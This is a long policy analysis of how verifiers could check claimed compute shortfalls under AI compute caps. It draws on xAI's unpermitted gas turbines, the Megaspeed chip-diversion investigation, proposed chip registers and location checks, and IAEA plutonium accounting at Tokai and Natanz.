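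The verifier should also check that the site uses the power it has. At a constant 84 MW, the site would be billed for about 60,500 MWh over 30 days. A bill for 40,000 MWh would mean an average draw of about 56 MW, which leaves enough power to run another 20,000 chips at full load. The supply might have been interrupted, because Texas now requires new large customers to accept disconnection in an emergency, but the grid operator could confirm when that happened. If there was no interruption, something other than a power shortage kept those 20,000 chips off.

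All of this assumes the verifier knows about every source of power. The example site could cover its 56 MW shortfall with its own generators.

### The gas turbines at xAI's data centres

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, did this on a large scale in Memphis, Tennessee. Its data centre there, Colossus 1, at first had a grid connection of only 8 MW, later raised to 150 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*. At 1.4 kW per chip, 8 MW would run fewer than 6,000 chips. In the meantime, the company used gas turbines, which it supplied through a gas main of its own, as The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported.

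In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. Aerial photographs taken on 9 April showed 35, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site. Memphis mayor Paul Young replied that only 15 were running. The group then commissioned a flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 turbines operating. The blogger Willison cites a figure of 33 hot turbines from The Guardian, though this may come from the same images.

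The mayor said that only 15 turbines were running, and the legal group describes him as speaking for xAI. xAI itself did not dispute the count in its reply or its legal defence. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reports that xAI replied that the turbines would have equipment to reduce emissions and that it was investing billions of dollars in the city. Its legal defence was that temporary turbines needed no permit for up to 364 days.

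The county health department approved xAI's permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, when imaging showed 24 on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. xAI has since removed the turbines the permit doesn't cover. The legal group credits its June threat to sue. *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee statement on behalf of Senator Whitehouse, says xAI removed them only after it had the permit. In December, a local board dismissed the opponents' appeal as moot.

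The company had meanwhile installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. The state's regulator considered them "temporary" and "mobile" and required no air permit. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that such turbines do need permits, but thermal images from almost two weeks later showed at least 15 still running, according to DroneXL (2026). The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the dispute concerned 69 turbines by October.

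On 30 October, a federal judge let the NAACP's suit over xAI's Colossus 2 turbines proceed, rejecting the argument that the turbines were mobile, but she had not yet ruled on the request to shut them down (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The state regulator replied that the order didn't bind it. The company says it will remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 as it completes a permanent 1.2 GW plant, for which Mississippi has already permitted 41 turbines (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, 2026). On 30 November, the federal government, which supports the company, asked for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

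These disputes are about air pollution. The company was not under a compute cap, and nobody in these accounts accuses it of hiding computation. But the disputes show that a developer can have more power than its grid connection supplies. In its complaint, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines in Southaven in April, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. Three turbines of that size would supply almost all of the 56 MW that the example site lacks.

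They also show that a count of hot turbines is a poor measure of computing. According to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), satellite images showed how many turbines were in Memphis, but the make and capacity of the 14 smaller ones remained unclear. One report put them at 2.5 MW each. The mayor's count and The Guardian's differ by 18 turbines. At 2.5 MW each, those 18 would add 45 MW, enough for about 32,000 chips at 1.4 kW each. At the average size of the Southaven turbines, they would add 330 MW, enough for about 236,000 chips.

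Not every developer that wants on-site generation can get it. The Vanguard USA cites a report from Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, that buyers of some large gas turbines wait more than five years. Mississippi's regulator let xAI keep some temporary turbines for five more months because the permanent ones were late. A developer that says it can't get generators may well be telling the truth, and should have orders, delivery dates or refusals from manufacturers to prove it.

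### Checking a power shortage from outside

A verifier can learn a good deal about a site's power without relying on the developer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images and energy monitoring among the methods a state can use without the other side's permission. Utility contracts and fuel records usually require the suppliers' cooperation.

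| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Utility contract | The maximum grid supply and its start date | Power from other sources; how much the site used |
| Substation meter | Grid power drawn at each hour | On-site generation; what the chips computed |
| Fuel deliveries | Roughly how much electricity the generators could have produced | Fuel stored from earlier; power for other uses |
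| Permits | Equipment the developer asked to install, and sometimes a duty to log its operation | Equipment without a permit |
| Satellite and aerial photographs | Construction dates; visible generators, transformers and cooling units | Whether the equipment is running; often its capacity |
| Thermal images | Which equipment was hot at that moment | Its exact output; the rest of the month |
| Cooling equipment | Roughly how much heat the site could remove | Whether it was in use, or built ahead of the power supply |

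Utility records are probably the best starting point, because a utility needs accurate meters to bill its customers. The utility also knows which transformers are late and when it expects to install them. But a state-owned utility may support its government's story, so in an agreement between rival states, the verifier would want its own meter at the substation.

Fuel records can reveal on-site generation that a substation meter misses. At an assumed efficiency of 35%, generating 56 MW takes 160 MW of gas, or about 3,800 MWh a day. A pipeline company would have to meter and bill for that amount. If it delivered no gas and no trucks brought other fuel, large gas or diesel generators couldn't have run for long.

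Permits are less reliable, because a developer may build first and apply later. In July 2026, Mississippi inspectors confirmed that a SpaceXAI subsidiary had begun construction in Southaven without the required water permits, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The permit for one property had expired in 2023. Aerial photographs could have revealed the work much earlier. A permit is more useful once it is in force. Ars Technica notes that Memphis residents had depended on occasional thermal images, whereas the permit requires xAI to record dates and times.

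Photographs can show that a building exists without showing when it received power. Oracle counted six of eight buildings at its data centre in Abilene, Texas, as delivered in September 2026, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. Epoch estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, but Kern says Oracle hasn't confirmed this. If those two are the same size as the others, they can draw about 206 MW together. At 1.4 kW per chip, a one-month error in the start date would amount to about 106 million chip-hours.

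Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, but only at one moment, so repeated flights on random days would help. If an undeclared generator runs on a third of all days, eight flights have about a 96% chance of catching it running at least once, provided the developer can't predict them and the camera has a clear view. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because large numbers of chips give off heat that is hard to mask, but they concede a developer might put a site underground or conceal its cooling.

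The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling system also limits how many can run. A site with cooling for 84 MW probably couldn't run 140 MW of equipment for long. Cooling for 140 MW is only weak evidence of evasion, because an honest developer might install it while waiting for the grid connection.

Wasil and colleagues expect rough energy measurements to reveal only large violations, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a well-resourced state's workloads by their power consumption. Testing a claimed power shortage is easier, because the verifier only has to add up the power supplies. If the example site draws its full 84 MW from the grid and generates another 56 MW for its chips from gas, it can power all 100,000 of them. The developer's claim that 40,000 chips had no electricity would then be false, even though the contract and the substation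 meter were accurate.

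## Checking whether exported chips are where they should be

A developer could also explain a shortfall by saying many of its chips are still in crates. No government has had to test that claim under a compute cap, but American officials face a similar problem when they enforce export controls. The United States forbids the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. If a buyer in Malaysia has fewer chips in its data centres than it imported, the rest may be in a warehouse or in China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to find out which.

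### The chips that Megaspeed imported

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which means at least 68,000 chips if the share is by number rather than value. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

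An Nvidia official said that staff had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centres. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. If "substantially" meant 98%, about 2,700 chips would still be missing.

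Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that US officials from BIS visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 and found servers sealed in shipping crates when they should have been in use. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) repeats this in a letter to the Commerce Secretary but cites the same newspaper, so the letter is not independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware suggests, as its own inference, that the crates point to a plan to send the servers to China. The crates are unlikely to explain the missing Blackwells, because Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, several months after the inspection.

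The timing of those purchases fits both a company waiting for data centres and one planning to smuggle. Either would have had good reason to buy before 15 May, when an American permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. The Trump administration later scrapped that system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that the imports exceeded the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed. This supports the claim that some chips had no data centre to run in, but it doesn't show that they were in a warehouse.

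Company records that Reuters obtained are better evidence of what Megaspeed ordered than of what it held, because Reuters could not establish which orders were fulfilled. According to The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals*, the largest orders include about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 52,000 chips at eight per server. Another order, from July 2025, was for 249 Blackwell modules from Aivres, a Californian supplier, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the records also don't show that hardware went to China.

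Double counting could explain part of the gap if Megaspeed moved servers between Malaysia and Indonesia and both countries recorded them as imports. The Standard mentions only one internal transfer of servers, which moved 200 machines between the Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. Those machines hold about 1,600 chips, far too few to account for the gap.

### What officials have and have not established

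The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In June 2025, BIS officials and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The two departments disclosed no charges when they described the case publicly in November 2026.

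On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology and will probably not get one. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* gives the official reason as a significant risk of diversion. This is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted anything. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the company says its business is lawful and complies with export controls. Singapore's prime minister said investigators had released Huang because they had no basis for prosecuting her, but were still investigating the company, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

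Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country, but his trade ministry is still checking. The ministry says it never gave Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary a permit to re-export chips, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Malaysia only began requiring such permits in July 2025, after most of the Blackwells had arrived, so the lack of one does not show whether any left before then.

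In November 2026, Bloomberg found that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips had been installed in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* explains that a borrower had offered the rack as security for a loan and that the bank's filing gave the rack's serial number. A public warranty database showed that the manufacturer was the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which declined to name its customer. Gill, in *Jensen Huang Said Blackwell Racks Wouldn't Fit In A 'Pocket Or Backpack'*, notes that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had sent hardware to the site. The discovery proves that restricted chips reached China, but not who sent them.

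Megaspeed announced on 12 November that it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The lawyers can confirm which chips are present by counting the ones Megaspeed shows them, but to find any that are missing, they need the serial numbers of every chip its suppliers shipped to it.

### Chip registers and serial-number inspections

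With a central register of serial numbers and owners, BIS could have looked up the Shanghai rack's last recorded owner in minutes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends a register that covers re-exports as well as sales from the United States, but acknowledges that including re-exports would require help from resellers and foreign governments. If the register listed only the first buyer, BIS could not use it to trace many chips past their first resale. In a separate case, Singapore has charged a Chinese businessman over two local companies' purchases of 917 servers from a third local firm, in 41 transactions. Prosecutors allege that the two companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to a crime committed by the seller.

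American law does not yet require such a register. BIS can add up past shipments from export filings, but it can't tell from them what is at a site today. Operators with Data Center Validated End-User authorisation had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 abolished that authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister, by contrast, said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Officials could compare the two figures to see when a company had imported far more chips than it was running.

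The register would also need to record when a chip leaves service. *Near-Term Verification Methods* cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is only about five chips, so the rate is uncertain, but it is far below the rough ceiling of 11% a year implied by Meta's log. At the centre's rate, a register of 100,000 chips would show about 450 replacements a year. An owner who blamed breakdowns for 5,000 chips missing after a year would be claiming about eleven times that number.

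During an on-site inspection, officials pick serial numbers at random and look for the matching chips. They need to do more than read the labels. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for equipment that was already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Epoch AI puts the value of the allegedly diverted chips at $2.5 billion.

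A replica that doesn't switch on looks much like a broken server. If a developer says 15,000 chips are dead, the inspector therefore has to establish both that they don't work and that they are the chips on the register. The best way to identify a working chip is attestation, in which the chip answers a challenge using a secret key stored in its hardware. A dead chip can't do this, so the inspector would have to open the server, examine the processor and perhaps send it to the manufacturer.

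Officials could also require owners to send chips in for inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip already in another country would probably arrive late, if at all. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. Unlike attestation, return requests work just as well for chips that are broken or still in crates. But no one has yet used them to enforce export controls, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

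Live video is cheaper than a visit. An inspector can direct an employee with a camera to a particular rack and ask to see a code or an open server, so that the owner can't simply play a recording. *Near-Term Verification Methods* rates video below a visit or a return request because the owner might substitute artificial video for the real picture. The ratings are its two authors' judgement, not the result of tests.

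### Measuring where a chip is by its response time

Chips that are running can also help to prove their own location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so:

*greatest possible distance = response time × speed of light ÷ 2*

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow response proves much less, because a congested or indirect connection can delay the response even from a chip in the next building.

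Someone who controlled the network or one of the trusted servers could also distort the measurement, so *Near-Term Verification Methods* recommends placing many servers near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific address. It estimates that the software on the chips would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will be optional for customers and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

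The table shows what each kind of check would find for a working chip, a chip in storage and a chip that has gone abroad.

| Check | Running at its declared site | In a crate at that site | Moved to another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Match the register | Match the register | May still match |
| Serial-number inspection | Chip present and running | Chip present, not connected | Chip absent, or a replica |
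| Return request | Arrives on time | Arrives on time | Late, or never arrives |
| Response time | Short enough to confirm the location | No answer | No answer, or a slow one |
| Customer usage records | Hours of use | None | None |

Response times and usage records are almost the same for a chip in a crate as for a smuggled one, so somebody has to physically inspect the chip to tell them apart. If Nvidia published the counts from its warehouse visits, they would therefore be better evidence in the Megaspeed case than anything from the data centres.

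### What 300 random checks can show

Random checks work for a chip register as they do for job records. If 1% of 100,000 registered chips are missing, the chance that 300 random checks include none of the missing chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An inspector who finds all 300 chips can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the registered chips are missing.

That still allows for nearly 1,000 missing chips. At an MFU of 50%, 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The verifier might tolerate that uncertainty under a cap of 10^26 FLOP on single training runs. But a developer already at the limit of an ownership cap could exceed it with far fewer chips.

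One missing chip is weak evidence of smuggling. If an honest operator had replaced 0.45% of its chips and forgotten to update the register, a check of 300 chips would have a 74% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector should ask for the repair record and the returned part before drawing any conclusion. If three of the 300 chips are missing, the best estimate for the whole register is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 200 to 2,900 chips. A larger sample would narrow the range, but the inspector may learn more from tracing those three chips.

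These figures assume that the inspector chooses chips at random from the whole register. Visiting only a few sites saves money but can make the figures wrong. Suppose the chips are spread over 50 buildings and all the missing ones should be in the same building. An inspector who draws all 300 chips from five randomly chosen buildings has a 90% chance of never visiting that building. Return requests avoid this problem because the inspector can use them to call in chips from all 50 buildings at once. A short deadline also makes it harder to move chips to wherever the inspector is checking.

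A sample drawn from the register can't include unregistered chips, however large it is. It would therefore miss the 1.5% of existing chips that Plan A expects governments to miss. The inspector can partly correct for this by also picking chips in the data hall and looking them up in the register. That finds unregistered chips at declared sites but not at secret ones. To detect chips at secret sites, the verifier needs production, sales and customs records from other parties, so that it can compare the number of chips that entered the country with the number on the register. The doubts about Megaspeed's Blackwells came from a comparison of this kind.

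Searching public trade records is unlikely to find all of the remaining chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of Epoch AI's figure for the Super Micro case alone.

### From possession to use

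A count shows who has the chips on a particular day, not how many chip-hours the chips ran, so the developer's explanation for a shortfall may be false even if the inspector finds every registered chip. Chips in racks could have run a secret job the night before. Chips in crates are more convincing, but only if intact seals show they stayed there all month. Conversely, chips that a developer has lost track of may have been too old or broken to run anything.

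The Megaspeed case also raises questions about who uses the chips. Megaspeed leases capacity at many of its Southeast Asian sites to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed's services were within the rules. A chip could therefore be at the location listed in its export papers while doing work for a company that could not have imported it into China.

*Near-Term Verification Methods* proposes compute provisioning audits to check how much computing cloud customers use. A cloud company would collect its records of which chips it assigned to each customer, along with billing data and, if available, measurements of utilization or power. For each job, it would multiply peak speed, utilization, active seconds and number of chips. It would then add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it billed. It would report twice a year to BIS or an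 approved auditor. Cloud companies would also need to share information with one another, because a customer could stay below a limit at each company while exceeding it overall.

An auditor who relies only on billing records can mistake an idle customer for a busy one. Suppose a customer reserves 2,000 H100s for 30 days, pays for all 1.44 million chip-hours and uses the chips for only 10 days. At a 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and a utilization of 50%, it performs about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the auditor counted every billed second as active, the total would be 2.6 × 10^24, three times the actual amount. Measurements from the chips would reveal the 20 idle days, so a customer that had really left its chips unused should want the auditor to see those measurements.

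The 2,000 chips gave the customer 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second of computing power throughout the month, including idle days. *Near-Term Verification Methods* defines computing power as a rate, in FLOP per second, whereas the compute performed is a total, in FLOP. A limit on training runs concerns the total, while a limit on the computing power a customer may rent, like an ownership cap, applies whether or not the chips run.

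The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 contains a limit of the second kind. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at its 8-bit speed, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

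The 2,000 chips in the example would exceed that threshold even if the customer never switched them on. The rule also adds together data centres that share workloads, and it can apply to chips that are already installed if the operator later starts serving a covered company. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know who the customers are and who owns them, but not the MFU or the active hours. The rule therefore expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checked its customers' identity and ownership.

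Limits on available computing power are easier to verify than limits on use, but less precise. A company could run 750 H100s for a year at a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 50%, performing about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, without crossing the threshold, yet another could need a licence after renting 800 and using them for a single afternoon. BIS can grant licences above the threshold, so it is not an absolute cap.

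The United States came closer to a true numerical cap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Today Headline's *Nvidia and the AI boom helps Malaysia’s Nationgate debut* describes proposed limits on the number of AI chips that Southeast Asian countries could buy. To enforce such limits, officials would have had to count imports and subtract re-exports, but not check whether the chips were switched on. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, according to the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded it, so there is no record of how officials would have handled a disputed count.

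Provisioning audits have not had a comparable test either, and they depend heavily on the cloud company's honesty. Megaspeed's internal records list about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between its own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. An invoice between two companies in the same group is weak evidence of whether the chips ran or stood idle. An auditor would need meter readings or would have to re-run some of the declared jobs.

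## Nuclear accounting at Tokai and Natanz

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with totals that fall short of what was expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert plutonium or enriched uranium from their civilian plants. At Tokai in Japan, the books showed less plutonium than the spent fuel should have contained, which raised the question of whether material had gone missing. At Natanz in Iran, thousands of centrifuges enriched far less uranium than they were supposed to, and the question was how much the plant was able to produce.

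### How a material balance works

The operator measures everything that enters or leaves an area of the plant, and from time to time stops to count what is there. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the calculation, which in words is:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. According to its books, it should have 120 kg left. If a count comes to 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

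The significance of the 3 kg depends on the kind of plant. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count one by one, the figure should be zero, and anything else points to a mistake or a missing item. A plant that handles powders and liquids will almost never get exactly zero, because every measurement has an error, some plutonium goes out with the waste, and some stays behind in places where it is hard to measure, such as pipes and filters. Compute accounting resembles this second case, although a chip register is more like the store of sealed assemblies.

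Errors can also produce a surplus. *Data*, from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of the government's plutonium programme, shows Tokai 1.0 kg short of plutonium in 2004. A year later, the plant had 0.6 kg more than it should have had, according to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*.

### The smallest loss a balance can detect

An inspector has to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. The IAEA usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a plant where no material has been diverted has a 5% chance of a gap larger than 1.645σ, so the inspector sets the threshold there.

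Now suppose that plutonium really is missing. The measured gap will scatter around the true loss, sometimes above it and sometimes below. For 95% of the results to exceed the alarm level, the true loss must be another 1.645σ higher:

*smallest reliably detected loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ*

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes how the IAEA once used this rule to work out what its accounting could achieve. The agency's goal was, and remained, to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. In 1990, Marvin Miller of MIT applied the rule to Rokkasho, a much larger Japanese reprocessing plant designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year, the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect there was 246 kg, or more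 than 30 bombs' worth.

The 1% would be a respectable result at a small plant. The table applies it to Tokai's 2004 output, the output planned for Rokkasho's test runs (both figures are from CNIC), and Miller's case.

| Plant | Plutonium | Error of 1% | Alarm level | Smallest reliably detected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai, 2004 | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 4.3 kg | 8.5 kg |
| Rokkasho, planned test runs | 3,500 kg | 35 kg | 58 kg | 115 kg |
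| Rokkasho, a full year | About 7,500 kg | 75 kg | 123 kg | 246 kg |

On these figures, inspectors would have about a 93% chance of noticing that 8 kg had gone missing at Tokai. At Rokkasho in a full year, they would have a 6% chance, barely above the 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing.

Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more losses but also raise more false alarms against honest operators. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. More frequent balances are a better solution in principle. Rokkasho would handle about 144 kg in a week, so with a 1% measurement error, a weekly balance could reliably detect losses as small as 4.7 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator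 would have to estimate the material inside the equipment while it was running. A thief could also avoid detection by taking a little every week.

### The 206 kg at Tokai

The Tokai plant dissolved spent reactor fuel and separated out the plutonium. By September 2002, it had processed 1,003 tonnes of fuel and recovered 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, according to *最近の我が国における保障措置の実施状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. The plant had also built up a plutonium shortfall of 206 kg since opening in 1977. When the ministry published that figure in January 2003, Dawn reported that enough plutonium for 25 nuclear bombs was unaccounted for.

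The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between how much plutonium the power companies estimated their reactors had produced, using computer codes, and how much the plant measured after dissolving the fuel. Some of the missing plutonium might therefore never have existed. But 206 kg was about 3% of the total, and experts quoted in OODA Loop's *Japan 'loses' 206kg of plutonium* found this surprisingly large, since the usual error in measuring liquid plutonium is 1% or less.

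The government, the operator and the IAEA had been looking for the cause since 1995. In 1996, government and IAEA inspectors began analysing samples from the liquid waste tanks. Their results disagreed with the operator's because the operator's method couldn't measure plutonium in sludge. Much of the sludge had been washed out of filters and reached the tanks without passing through the vessel where the plant measured incoming plutonium. When the operator used a better method, its figure for the plutonium in the tanks rose from 22 kg to 94 kg, which agreed with the inspectors' figures.

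In April 2003, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003) divided the 206 kg as follows.

| Explanation | Plutonium | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sludge that bypassed the measuring vessel | 106 kg | Samples from the waste tanks, and an estimate for waste already turned into glass |
| Radioactive decay before the plant measured the fuel | 29 kg | Calculation |
| Plutonium stuck to discarded fuel cladding | 12 kg | Neutron detector developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory |
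| Still unexplained | 59 kg | None beyond the expected error |

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. Such an error could explain only part of the discrepancy. The sludge and cladding contained plutonium that the operator had failed to measure, and the 29 kg had decayed into other elements. Errors in the reactor codes are a plausible explanation for the last 59 kg, but nobody showed that they were the cause.

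### Who accepted the explanation

In January, before the final breakdown, the IAEA backed Japan, saying that it "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted", according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. In April, the ministry said the IAEA had also confirmed the revised figures. It considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors of measurement and calculation.

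Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, questioned how Japan could arrive at figures as precise as 12, 29 and 106 kg when plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is so hard to measure and the fuel's original composition was uncertain. His objection is strongest for the cladding and decay figures, which depended on a new instrument and on assumptions about old fuel. It is weaker for the sludge, because two outside parties had taken their own samples and most of the plutonium was still in the tanks.

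Whether 59 kg is reassuring depends on whether the measurement errors over the 25 years were constant or independent. If the same 1% bias affected every measurement, the error on 6.9 tonnes would be 69 kg and the alarm level 113 kg. The original gap of 206 kg would have set off the alarm, but 59 kg would not. If each year's error was independent, some would have cancelled out, leaving an error of only about 14 kg on the total. A gap of 59 kg would be more than four times that. The ministry said the plant had regularly measured less plutonium than the reactor calculations predicted, which suggests a constant bias. But somebody who removed a little plutonium every year would leave the same pattern, so the ministry also relied on cameras, seals, inspections and the difficulty of entering the shielded room that held the waste tanks.

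The remaining gap of 59 kg is still more than seven times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. The accounts alone could not rule out a diversion of that size, because they could show only that the gap was no larger than the expected error, assuming a constant bias.

The inquiry was also slow, taking eight years from the creation of the working group, whereas the IAEA aims to detect a loss within a month. The ministry conceded that it should have corrected the accounts sooner. At least one correction is now routine. Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) allows for natural decay in its figures for the country's separated plutonium.

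Lyman describes two other plants that help show why time did less harm at Tokai than it might have. At a nearby fuel factory, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator said it was stuck inside the equipment, but its detectors had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg, so the measurements couldn't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure the plutonium directly. The operator resisted at first, but after the gap became public it spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment. By November 1996, it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

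At the Thorp plant in Britain, a gap in the accounts led staff to discover a leak from a broken pipe. The pipe had been leaking for about eight months when the safeguards department noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference in March 2005. A month later, the operator found a pool of liquid containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. An investigator who considered only theft and statistical error as explanations for the missing plutonium would have overlooked a dangerous fault.

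### Natanz and the missing output

Natanz uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Analysts measure this enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). If each IR-1, the standard centrifuge at Natanz, could really deliver 2 SWU a year, 3,000 of them would deliver 6,000.

More than half of the 8,700 centrifuges at Natanz stood idle at the end of 2009, according to *Iran said to be faltering in enrichment push*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Nevada Appeal. The number of working machines had fallen from 5,000 in May to just over 3,900 in November, and those still running produced about half as much as expected. The report cites a study by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a think tank that follows nuclear programmes.

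The reason for Natanz's low output mattered because Iran had just disclosed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, and analysts were using Natanz to estimate what Fordow could do. In one scenario, Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* estimates that 3,000 machines running at 0.5 SWU each, the rate it gives for Natanz, would need 0.6 years to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb. At 2 SWU each, the IR-1's estimated capacity, they would need 0.1 years.

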